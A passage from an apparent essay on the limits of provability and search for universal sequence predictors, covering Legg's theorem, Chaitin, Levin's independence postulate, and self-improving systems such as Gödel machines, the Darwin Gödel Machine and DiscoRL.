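A new axiom can supply the missing proof, which testing cannot do. If p really is in P_n, mathematicians can add that statement to F as an axiom, and the enlarged system is sound if F is.

### The price of an axiom

This looks like cheating, and Chaitin thought so in a similar case. Some facts follow only from principles as complex as the facts themselves. In *Randomness in Arithmetic and The Decline and Fall of Reductionism* (1993), he wrote that a formal system can prove such facts only by assuming them, "which means you're not using reasoning".

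The new axiom is also long, because it contains the whole text of p, which by the lower bound has complexity above n − c. No notation can make the enlarged system much shorter than that, because a program that lists its theorems could also search them for a member of P_n. Stating n = 1,000,000 takes only about 30 bits, so the program that lists the theorems must contain nearly a million bits of information. If p is as short as possible, Legg's contradiction returns at an n not far above a million, and the enlarged system still cannot prove that any particular program belongs to P_n for n = 2,000,000.

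A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, about the length of a 20,000-word essay. Such an axiom would therefore be easy to write down if someone knew which million bits to write, but finding that out is difficult.

Coin tosses can supply the bits for some true axioms. F proves that fewer than one in a million of the coin-tossed lists described earlier fail, so we could toss the coins and add as an axiom the statement that our list succeeds. *Are Random Axioms Useful?* (2011) considers similar axioms, which state that a random string has high complexity.

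Such axioms are almost certainly true, but they are little help with anything else. If more than one list in a million gave an axiom from which F could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, then F could already prove the hypothesis without a new axiom. This is because all of those axioms would be false if the hypothesis were false, and F proves that fewer than one in a million are false. The same reasoning works for any question chosen before the coins are tossed.

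### Short axioms

The new axioms logicians usually study are short, and there is some reason to believe them. One states that F is consistent. If F is consistent, it cannot prove this, but anyone who trusts F should accept it. If we add to ZF the axiom that ZF is consistent, we can prove that the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF runs for ever. A *reflection principle* goes further and adds, for every sentence A, the axiom "if F proves A, then A". *Large cardinal axioms* assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove they exist.

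Gödel pointed out that stronger systems often settle questions that weaker ones leave open. Koellner (2018) gives the standard example in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, can prove it. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and the pattern continues up into set theory.

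These steps add very few bits. A program that already contains F needs only a few extra instructions to write out the statement that F is consistent, add it as an axiom, and do the same for the enlarged system. Repeating this a million times requires a short loop and about 30 bits for the number of repetitions. The value of m that Legg's proof guarantees rises by no more than this added length. Large cardinal axioms require somewhat more bits. House's machine for ZFC with a powerful axiom of this kind takes only about 3,000 more bits than his machine for Peano arithmetic, which suggests that m rises by a few thousand at most. At n = 1,000,000, neither system proves that any program is in P_n.

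At low values of n, a short axiom can settle whether a predictor is in P_n. Suppose n is so small that C_n contains only 000… and 111…. Let p be a predictor that repeats the last bit while it searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, and outputs 0 forever once it finds one. (Koellner notes that Georg Kreisel showed the hypothesis can be stated so that a finite calculation would refute it if it were false.) If the hypothesis is true, p learns both sequences, but if it is false, p eventually outputs 0 forever and never learns 111…. So "p is in P_n" is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and any axiom that settles one settles the other.

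### Can a theorem be more complex than its axioms?

Chaitin's remark that a twenty-pound theorem cannot be derived from ten pounds of axioms suggests that, in general, no theorem can be much more complex than the axioms behind it. Legg's theorem might look like an example, since "p is in P_n" contains a complex program.

The rule is false for Kolmogorov complexity. Peano arithmetic proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every number n, and if n has a million random digits, that equation is far more complex than the axioms. In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (2005), Calude and Jürgensen tried to keep the rule by using a different measure, δ, which is a sentence's complexity minus its length. The equation about a million-digit number is complex but also very long, so its δ is low. They prove that every sound system with enough arithmetic has a bound N that no theorem's δ exceeds.

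We learn very little about provability from this bound. For every sentence A, true or false, F proves "0 = 0 or A". The new sentence is only a few symbols longer than A, and a short program can recover A from it, so A's δ is at most slightly higher than the new sentence's. So if no theorem has a δ above N, then no sentence, provable or not, has a δ above N plus a constant. Calude and Jürgensen derive their bound from the grammar of the formal language, which unprovable sentences also obey. They warn against using the bound to measure a system's power.

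Raatikainen has a better explanation of what is wrong with the rule. He thinks the rule comes from confusing the use of an expression with the mention of it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher W. V. Quine, Boston has about 800,000 inhabitants, but the word "Boston" has six letters. Similarly, a sentence can be complex as text, or it can assert that something is complex. For a program p of a million random bits, "p = p" and "p is in P_n" are about equally complex as text. F proves the first immediately but cannot prove the second for large n, because only the second implies that p is complex.

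### Gödel's theorem-proving machine

Decades before Legg, Gödel considered a machine that might work perfectly without anyone being able to prove it. Koellner quotes the remark from *A Logical Journey* (1996), the logician Hao Wang's record of his conversations with Gödel. Gödel held that his theorems "do not rule out the possibility" of a theorem-proving computer that is in fact equivalent to mathematical intuition. But in that case, he said, either we don't know the computer's exact specification or "we do not know that it works correctly". In an earlier version, which Wang published in *From Mathematics to Philosophy* (1974), Gödel also said that people might discover such a machine empirically, though he thought its existence very unlikely.

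He reasons that if mathematicians knew the machine's specification and knew that everything it proved was true, they would also know that it was consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, the machine cannot prove its own consistency. The mathematicians would therefore know something the machine could not prove, so it would not be equivalent to them after all.

The physicist Roger Penrose rejected the possibility that Gödel had left open. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that Gödel's theorem shows that human intuition and insight "cannot be reduced to any set of computational rules" (quoted in Copeland's *The Mathematical Objection*). But the theorem supports only a more careful claim from the same book, quoted by Koellner, that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm". They might still be using a sound algorithm without knowing that it is sound.

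Koellner supports this with two formal results about a set of axioms covering arithmetic, truth, and what an idealised mathematician could prove. William Reinhardt showed that these axioms are consistent with the mathematician proving exactly the same arithmetical statements as some machine. Timothy Carlson showed that it is even consistent for the mathematician to know that such a machine exists, though the mathematician cannot know which machine it is. Wright (1995), in *Intuitionists Are Not Turing Machines*, raises a related possibility that he thinks Penrose overlooked. A formal system might capture all of human arithmetic but have axioms that no human could comprehend.

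A defender of Penrose could reply that if someone found the machine, mathematicians could check its axioms one by one, see that each was true, and conclude that the machine was sound. That might work if the axioms were few and readable, but a million-bit program whose parts made no sense separately might have no axioms they could check individually.

Penrose claimed that nobody can know a certain machine to be sound, and concluded that no such machine exists. Legg's step from certifying a predictor to finding one is similar, and Gödel's remark is a good answer to both.

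However, Legg's limit is harder to get around than Gödel's. If F is consistent, one short and plausible axiom is enough to prove its consistency, but no short axiom will prove that a particular program is in P_n when n is far above the threshold. Suppose a program of 100,000 bits could list every statement that mathematicians will ever be able to prove, including those that depend on axioms nobody has thought of yet. If those statements are consistent, mathematicians will never be able to prove that a particular program is in P_n when n is much above 100,000. Gödel concluded more generally that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof can settle.

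### Chaitin's quasi-empirical mathematics

Chaitin reached a conclusion about mathematics that resembles Legg's conclusion about AI. He made the case in several essays, mostly using the halting probability of randomly generated programs. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A formal system can determine only a limited number of the halting probability's bits. The limit is the system's own complexity plus a constant.
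2. The halting probability has infinitely many bits, so mathematics as a whole has infinite complexity, while each formal system has only finite complexity.
3. New axioms can determine more bits, but the enlarged system has a limit too. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) makes the same point about enlarging the axioms.
4. Mathematicians should therefore go on adding axioms, and should be willing to accept them for their useful consequences, as physicists accept new laws, even when the axioms are not self-evident.

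In *The Halting Probability Omega* (2006), Chaitin calls this view "quasi-empirical", a term he credits to the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In *From Philosophy to Program Size* (2003), he discusses one candidate for a new axiom, the conjecture P ≠ NP. It states that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture but have no proof.

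Chaitin also cites Gödel in support. In *Two philosophical applications of algorithmic information theory* (2003), he quotes Gödel's view that mathematics must need either a great number of evident axioms or "evident axioms of great complication". Both options require the axioms to be evident, so the passage doesn't support adopting axioms that are merely useful. Chaitin thinks Gödel reluctantly accepted adopting those too, because of his own incompleteness theorem.

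He acknowledges two difficulties. First, statements without a known proof may have proofs that nobody has found. In *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* (2004) he says the problem is "knowing that they are irreducible". Second, different groups of mathematicians might adopt axioms that contradict each other.

I think the first difficulty is more serious, and it weakens the step from the third point to the fourth. The theorem shows that any given system leaves many bits of the halting probability undecided, but mathematicians rarely need those bits. It doesn't show that P ≠ NP is unprovable, so it gives no particular reason to accept P ≠ NP as an axiom instead of looking for a proof. People may have other good reasons to assume it, such as decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms, but those don't depend on Chaitin's theorem.

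Raatikainen objects to an earlier step in the argument. Chaitin sometimes described irreducible facts as true for no reason, meaning that no simpler principle implies them. In a 2006 mailing-list post, *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, Raatikainen replied that many simple and beautiful theorems follow only from axioms more complex than themselves. "There is no largest prime number" might be an example, since it is much shorter than any usual list of axioms for arithmetic, yet nobody would call it true for no reason.

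He also showed that adding complexity need not add useful power. He started with Robinson arithmetic, a very weak system without mathematical induction, and added finitely many true statements of the form "program P never halts". The extended system still proves hardly any ordinary theorems, though by his reckoning its complexity limit can be higher than that of second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics.

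Chaitin's side has a partial answer. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) shows that adding *every* true statement of the form "K(s) > N" to Peano arithmetic lets it prove every true arithmetical statement that a finite calculation could refute if it were false. But no program can list all these axioms, so the resulting theory is not a formal system that anyone could use.

### Usefulness as evidence for a predictor

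Raatikainen's two objections barely affect Legg's argument, because Legg never claimed that a predictor's power is true for no reason or that complex axioms are strong. A much more serious objection is that people may not need what is unprovable. Mathematicians can mostly do without the bits of the halting probability, and AI developers may likewise be able to do without a member of P_n.

Chaitin's remedy also works less well for Legg's statements than for some mathematical conjectures. If the Riemann hypothesis is false, a long enough calculation will find a counterexample. Koellner points out that Peano arithmetic with the hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, so a false axiom would eventually lead to a contradiction. A false axiom of the form "p is in P_n" may never lead to one, since in general no finite calculation can refute it. Good predictions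 would show that p is useful, but p could still fail on some other sequence in C_n.

A computer also can't get around the threshold by choosing useful axioms according to a fixed rule. All the axioms it would ever accept, and their consequences, would form a single formal system, and a program not much longer than the rule could list them. If that system were consistent, Legg's theorem would apply to it, with a threshold not far above the length of the program. To get much further, the computer would need information that the rule does not contain. Alan Turing thought that mathematicians get past any one system by intuition. In Copeland's account of his view, they use intuition to select the right theorem-proving machine, and the rest of the work is mechanical.

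## Whether experiment escapes the same limit

An experimenter does not need a proof, so Legg's theorem does not apply directly to a search by trial and error. But the lower bound on complexity still limits what a search by any method can find, given the information it starts with or receives.

### A search that receives nothing from outside

Suppose a search program of *a* bits takes no input, prints a program p and halts. Then, as in Legg's proof, K(p) is at most *a* plus a constant, so p cannot be in P_n when n is well above *a*.

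How the program searches makes no difference. It may list the proofs in F, breed programs and keep the fittest, or train neural networks on puzzles it generates, and it may test each candidate for longer than the age of the universe. However, the *a* bits must include everything the search uses, such as the number n, any stored data, and the seed of any pseudo-random generator (a routine that turns a short seed into a long string that looks random).

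For example, suppose a search program of 10,000 bits is meant to find a member of P_n for n = 1,000,000. On its own, it can only output programs with a complexity of about 10,000 bits or less. The other 990,000 bits or so must come from data, random choices, or its builders, who would have to write them into the program.

A short program can list every possible program, so its list will eventually include members of P_n. But someone still has to specify which entry to use, and giving the position of a member of P_n takes nearly a million bits.

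Repeated self-improvement doesn't help much either. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) reports a proof by Mahoney that the complexity of a self-improving program grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Anyone who has the first version can rebuild the millionth by running it for a million rounds, so a description of the millionth needs only the first version and the number of rounds, which takes very few bits to state.

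The limit is no reason to prefer experiment to proof. It applies to both, because Legg's proof search is a search that receives no outside information. If someone supplied the missing 990,000 bits, an experimenter could run the resulting predictor, and a mathematician who trusted the bits could add an axiom stating that the predictor belongs to P_n.

The limit on finding a member of P_n holds even for searches with unlimited time, so the objection that Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time doesn't weaken it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that for learners with limited computing power, computation can create useful new information. A table of the first billion digits of pi, for example, has very low complexity but is useful to someone who has no time to calculate them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly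 notes that the conservation of information "sets a ceiling; it does not choose an empirical method". Two searches with the same information can differ greatly in what they find within a year, which is a good reason not to use Kolmogorov complexity to measure practical progress.

### Coin tosses

Random numbers are an easy source of complexity. Levin (2013) points out in *Forbidden Information* that no algorithm can generate long strings that resist compression to half their length, but "a set of dice does a perfect job".

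A search that uses coin tosses can therefore output programs of any complexity. But to output a member of P_n, it also needs specific facts about which programs run forever. Guessing h outright means guessing n + 1 bits, which succeeds with probability about 2^(−(n+1)).

Some other random method might do better, since P_n has infinitely many members and knowing h is only one way to build a member. But chance cannot help when only one infinite sequence will do, because a random process can generate a particular infinite sequence with positive probability only if an ordinary program can generate it too. *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) cites this theorem, which dates from 1956.

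When many answers are acceptable, chance sometimes helps. In a guessing game equivalent to one of Bienvenu and Porter's examples, a player faces an endless list of calculations, some of which never finish, and must name a number for each. The player loses if any number equals the result of its calculation. No program can win this game. But if the player can choose from 2^(k+1) numbers for the kth calculation, random choices win with a probability of at least 58 per cent. With only k + 1 numbers to choose from, no random method has any chance of winning.

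Random choices also worked for the coin-tossed list described earlier, which almost certainly gets at least one bit right on every sequence in C_n. They do not work for membership of P_n. The following argument is in neither Legg's paper nor Levin's, but it uses a weighted vote of the kind that Littlestone and Warmuth studied:

1. Suppose a search program of *a* bits can toss as many coins as it likes and outputs a member of P_n with probability q.
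2. Build a predictor that simulates the search for every possible series of coin tosses. This produces a pool of programs. Give each one a starting weight equal to the probability that the search outputs it.
3. Some of these programs never answer on certain inputs, so the predictor has to know when to stop waiting. Build into it a number slightly below the total weight of the programs that always answer. Before each prediction, it waits until programs with this much weight have answered every input up to the current length. The number must be accurate to within a fraction of q, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits.
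4. The predictor then takes a weighted vote of these programs, halving a program's weight for each past error. The members of P_n start with a combined weight of q, and each makes finitely many errors on any sequence in C_n. It follows, much as in the proof for weighted majority, that the vote also makes finitely many errors.
5. The predictor is therefore in P_n. Its length is about *a* + log₂(1/q), which by the lower bound must be at least about n. So q is at most about **2^(−(n − a))**.

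Ignoring some much smaller terms, the probability of success in the example with a 10,000-bit search and n = 1,000,000 is at most about 2^(−990,000). Each missing bit halves the chance of success, as if it had to be guessed.

### Levin's theorem and his postulate

Levin had proved a similar result for a different task. It concerns a program that answers yes or no to some questions, runs forever on others, and can imitate every other program of this kind. The task is to answer every question while agreeing with the program wherever it gives an answer. Anyone who could consistently settle every statement of Peano arithmetic could do this. No algorithm can, and Levin regards that fact as the mathematical essence of Gödel's theorem.

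Many sets of answers would be acceptable, so Gödel's theorem leaves open whether something other than an algorithm could produce one of them. Levin mentions an artificial formal system that no algorithm can complete but that random choices complete with 99 per cent probability.

He used *mutual information* to show that Peano arithmetic is different. Mutual information is the number of bits saved by describing two strings together. For strings x and y, it is K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y). Two copies of the same 1,000-bit random string share about 1,000 bits, while two strings from separate coin tosses almost certainly share very few.

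Computation cannot increase the information a string contains about a fixed target by more than a constant. Random processes can do so only by luck, and the chance of gaining k bits is about 2^(−k). Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) compares this to interrogation: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

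Levin later proved that any acceptable set of answers to all n-bit questions contains nearly n bits of information about the halting probability. A random method therefore has very little chance of producing one. Davis (2003, *message from Leonid Levin*) forwarded a note in which Levin put this chance at no more than n^4/2^n, which is below 10^(−22) for n = 100. Bienvenu and Porter extended the theorem to a family of similar tasks, including the guessing game with k + 1 choices.

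These theorems cover algorithms and chance. For physical processes in general, Levin offers only a conjecture, the *Independence Postulate*. Suppose a mathematical statement of j bits defines one sequence, and directions of k bits are enough to locate another in the physical world. Under the postulate, the two sequences share fewer than j + k + c bits of information, where c is a small constant.

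For example, the directions to a mathematical library are short, so the postulate implies that all its books together contain very little information about the full list of true statements of arithmetic. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) uses the same example to argue against Gödel's hope that mathematicians could settle every question by recognising new axioms as evident.

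The postulate also applies to h, which has a short definition but contains close to a million bits of information when n = 1,000,000. If the postulate is true, no book, database or genome that can be found with short directions contains more than a small part of this information. A library with every possible value of h would contain the right one, but the directions to it would be about a million bits long.

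Levin argues that scientists explain complicated processes through simpler ones, using deterministic and random models, and that neither kind of model creates information about a target. Any exception would have to be an elementary process with no further explanation. He accepts that nobody can rule out such a process and calls the postulate unprovable, comparing it to the claim that power cannot be generated from uniform heat. Bienvenu and Porter leave open whether the postulate is true.

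In the note that Davis forwarded, Levin wrote that his task was impossible "NO MATTER WHAT METHODS ARE ALLOWED". The logician Stephen Simpson objected that the methods could include an oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. Levin replied in a second message that he meant the claim literally, even if the oracle at Delphi was still standing, and that he would doubt any oracle that claimed to have such information.

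Levin argued against a view close to Legg's. Simpson (2003), in *ASL Annual Meeting*, quotes the logician Alasdair Urquhart's summary of this view, that people will have to use informal or perhaps physical methods because Gödel showed that formal ones don't work. Urquhart named Chaitin as someone who argues somewhat along these lines. Simpson agrees with Levin that trying to overcome Gödel's theorem with physical or random sources "seems misguided".

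### Data and evolution

Observational data contain plenty of information, but it is mostly about the world rather than arithmetic. Levin jokes that the true statements of arithmetic likewise have little information about the stock market. Someone who wants to predict prices or English text needs facts that the axioms of arithmetic don't supply, such as which letters tend to follow which. Experiment can supply such facts, which is an advantage over proof, but this advantage has nothing to do with Legg's theorem. It would remain even if F could prove every true statement about P_n.

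A search for a member of P_n needs what Legg calls "some kind of special information", which the sequences do not supply. People cannot get much of it by running programs and watching which ones keep printing. A short program could repeat the whole experiment if it were given the time at which the observers stopped watching, so the results contain hardly more information than it takes to state that time. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second completes only about 3 × 10^25 steps in a year, and that number takes fewer than 100 bits to write down.

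Evolution combines random mutation with processes that follow physical laws. If a computer could in principle simulate those laws, evolution amounts to a search program that tosses coins. The program's length *a* counts the bits needed to specify the laws, the initial conditions and how to locate a particular organism. The voting argument then limits the program's chance of producing a member of P_n to about 2^(−(n − a)). A genome can hold billions of bits, but they would have to be the right bits for a member of P_n.

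This reasoning fails if the laws of physics are not computable, or if the initial conditions already contained the right information. In either case, the only remaining obstacle is the Independence Postulate. It directly limits information about h, but ruling out every other member of P_n would also require proving that each one shares a similar amount of information with some briefly defined object.

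Natural selection gives no reason to expect such information either. Organisms benefit from predicting events that happen around them. If Hibbard is right that the sequences responsible for Legg's theorem never occur in practice, being able to predict them would not help an organism survive. The same doubt applies to information from a program's builders, since they acquired their knowledge through evolution and experience.

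### What tests can show

Suppose that a search has nevertheless produced a member of P_n. Tests cannot reveal this, because a test records the predictor's answers to finitely many inputs, and any such record is compatible with both membership and non-membership:

- If every answer was right, another program could give the same answers to those inputs and output 0 for all others. Once C_n contains 111111…, that program is not in P_n.
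- If every answer was wrong, we could take a member of P_n and change its answers to those inputs so that they match the record. This adds only finitely many errors on any sequence, so the altered program is still in P_n.

The size of the predictor's code can be more informative than its test results. However well it does in tests, a 100-kilobyte program (800,000 bits) is too short to be in P_n for n = 1,000,000, unless the constant c is very large.

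Tests can measure how often a predictor errs on questions from a particular source. Suppose testers draw 10,000 questions independently from a large collection, and the predictor answers all of them correctly. If its true error rate on the collection were 0.05 per cent or more, the probability of this result would be at most 0.9995^10,000, or about 0.7 per cent. The testers can therefore be more than 99 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.05 per cent.

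If the predictor makes some errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar guarantee. For 10,000 questions, the testers can be 99 per cent confident that the true error rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the observed one. Neither calculation depends on how the predictor works, so both are valid even for a program far too complex to analyse. Confirming a very low error rate takes many more tests. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million questions without an error.

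Choosing the best of many candidates weakens the guarantee. Suppose 100 predictors take the first test, each has a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, and no two err on the same questions. The probability that at least one gets a perfect score is then about 49 per cent. The testers can avoid this problem by giving the winner 10,000 new questions.

The guarantee also requires that the questions be drawn independently from the same source as those the predictor will face in use. Consecutive bits of one sequence do not meet this condition. In the sequence 101001000100001…, the runs of zeros eventually exceed 10,000 bits. A program that always outputs 0 can then predict 10,000 bits in a row correctly, although it will still make infinitely many errors.

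Even with better test questions, a good score would not be evidence that a predictor belongs to P_n. Testers need to know the correct answers, so in practice they can only use sequences from C_n that can be computed reasonably fast. Legg's short predictor from Lemma 6.2 eventually predicts all of these correctly, yet it is not in P_n for large n. The tests leave out the very slow sequences that make it hard for a predictor to qualify for P_n.

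Unlike proof, experiment can find a program without certifying it. For n above the threshold, a search through the proofs of F produces nothing, whereas a search by trial can stop as soon as a candidate passes its tests. If the search has somehow received the right information from outside, that candidate may be in P_n, even though neither its test results nor any proof in F can show that it is.

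## How powerful learners have been found in practice

Legg's claim that powerful AI can come only from experiment is also a forecast, which we can check against the history of the field. But the forecast could come true for reasons other than Legg's. Engineers also test things when a proof is possible but would take too much work, or when nobody knows enough about the conditions of use to state what they would have to prove.

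### Turing's child machines

Alan Turing recommended an experimental approach 56 years before Legg's theorem. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He didn't expect the first "child machine" to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two.

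Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

Turing preferred this method because it required less work. He estimated that about sixty people, programming at his own rate, would need fifty years to write the adult program by hand. The paper discusses Gödel's theorem as an objection to the idea that machines can think, not as an argument for experiment.

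### A machine that waits for a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later co-supervised Legg's thesis, proposed the opposite method in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any standard learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher has axioms about the hardware, the machine's own code, the environment and what counts as success. For example, one axiom might state that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain pair of input bits is 11. The search then works as follows:

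1. The proof searcher runs small programs that write proofs. Such a program can also write a candidate for the machine's new code.
2. The searcher checks whether a proof has reached the *target theorem*, which states that switching to the candidate now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code as it is.
3. If so, the machine switches. The new code may replace everything, including the proof searcher.
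4. If not, the search continues.

The target theorem is true only if switching to the new code now is better than waiting, which leaves open the chance of finding a better rewrite later. The machine therefore doesn't just take the first small gain it can prove. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

Legg's theorem does not rule out such a machine, because the target theorem only compares two courses of action in one kind of environment. For example, the axioms about the hardware might be enough to prove that a rewrite produces exactly the same outputs in half the time, and that proof would not imply that the new code is complex.

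Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. He thinks this should not worry anyone, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either", but people often adopt improvements without one.

### A machine that runs tests

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the self-rewriting program but replaced the proof with a test. They worked with coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. They argue that most changes to such an agent cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. Even adding a tool for running tests may not help, because its effect depends on how the language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

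With the random choices fixed, running an agent on 200 coding tasks is a finite calculation, so F can prove how many it solves. The proof is little more than a record of the run. F cannot prove how the agent will do on tasks users haven't sent yet, but only because its axioms contain no information about those tasks, not because of Gödel's theorems.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with an archive that contains a single simple agent. It has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then has five steps:

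1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then more tasks if it passes.
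5. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last step deliberately departs from hill climbing, in which a search builds only on the best version so far. In the best agent's lineage, scores fell below the parent's at rounds 4 and 56, but later descendants outscored every earlier agent. A Gödel machine could accept such a temporary loss only if it proved that doing so would lead to a better result.

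Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two collections of programming tasks. SWE-bench uses real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot uses exercises in several languages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the starting agent and by the best agent from each search.

| Search | Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, same language model | 20.0 | 50.0 |
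| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot (full), same language model | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The improvements were ordinary engineering. For example, the agents learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

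Three comparisons suggest that self-modification and the archive both help. When the original agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon levelled off. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, it made very little progress on SWE-bench. A "greedy" version that always built on the highest scorer reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench, against 50.0 for the full system.

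Some of the measured gain is probably luck. During the search, the best Polyglot agent solved 38.0 per cent of a 50-task sample, but it solved only 30.7 per cent of the full collection. A score on 50 tasks can easily be six or seven points too high by chance, and choosing the best of many agents makes a lucky score more likely. On the other collection, whose tasks played no part in the selection, the agents from both searches also beat the starting agent, though the Polyglot agent did so by only 4.5 points. With other language models, the Polyglot agent improved by little more than one point, which is weak support for Zhang and colleagues' view that the improvements carry over between models.

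The system also changed less of itself than its name suggests, since the language model and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent still fell short of the leading closed-source systems of the time.

Later systems also relied on tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from late 2025, judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing the true productivity of an agent's line would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, developers can only estimate that productivity from test results.

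*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding and lets agents rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has an agent rewrite its code based on a comparison of several agents' attempts at the same task, rather than on one agent's attempt, usually a recent failure.

### Learning rules found by search

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the software around a language model. Other projects have used automated search to find the learning algorithm itself.

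A reinforcement learning agent usually predicts something useful, such as its future reward, and an *update rule* determines how its predictions and behaviour change after each experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020), from DeepMind, describes a program that learned both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions. It found its own substitute for the usual estimates of future reward. Although the search used only toy environments, the resulting rule also achieved what the paper calls "non-trivial performance" on Atari video games.

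The successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. According to *disco rl*, a summary of that work (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the researchers searched over the weights of a neural network, the "meta-network", which replaces a hand-written update rule. The weights start out random, so the initial rule is random too. A large population of agents learns using this rule, each agent in its own environment. The researchers then use the agents' performance to calculate how to adjust the weights so that future agents will learn better, and repeat the process.

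The search produced the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it on two collections of environments that the search had not used, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games (Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban). They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks, and that it got stronger as the number and variety of training environments increased.

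*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, also reports that Disco103 matched or surpassed human-designed rules on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter. Of the three, only Crafter was not used to discover the rule. The paper adds that success with a single agent may not extend to cooperation, because when two agents learn together, each one's learning changes the situations and rewards the other faces.

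According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller follow-up, the search for Disco57 took about 600 million steps of experience per game to reach its best rule, or about 34 billion steps in total. After the rule was found, Oh and colleagues examined what the agents had learned to predict. The predictions included upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future choices would be, though nobody had specified either as a target.

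AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches through programs written in ordinary code. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the models then change the best programs further. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a family of algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. Such an algorithm plays against itself repeatedly and tracks how much better each alternative would have done at each decision. It then chooses the promising alternatives more often.

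The measure of success was *exploitability*, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain against the resulting strategy. The search produced an algorithm called VAD-CFR, which did well both on the games used in the search and on games held back for testing. Over 18 games, it always ranked among the top three algorithms and had the lowest exploitability in 15.

This success depended partly on mathematics, because the search started from an algorithm with a proof that its average regret shrinks towards zero. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this means its average strategy approaches one that no opponent can exploit. The proof for the original algorithm doesn't automatically cover every modified version.

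### What theory has contributed

The most ambitious attempts to derive a practical learner from theory have done badly. In 2008 Legg reported that efforts to scale down Solomonoff induction and AIXI had produced no practical algorithm that mainstream researchers had adopted. In 2026 Sterkenburg questioned whether Solomonoff induction is a useful ideal for designing machine-learning methods.

Legg saw more hope for theory "on a somewhat less grand scale". Context tree weighting is one such success, and another is the automatic learning rate for temporal difference learning, described earlier. Hutter and Legg (2008), in *Temporal Difference Updating without a Learning Rate*, derive it in four steps:

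1. For each past visit to a situation, measure the squared difference between the current estimate of future reward and the rewards that really followed the visit. Add these up to get the total error.
2. Use calculus to find the estimates that minimise this total. The best estimate for a situation is the average of what followed each visit to it, with recent visits counting for more if the environment may change.
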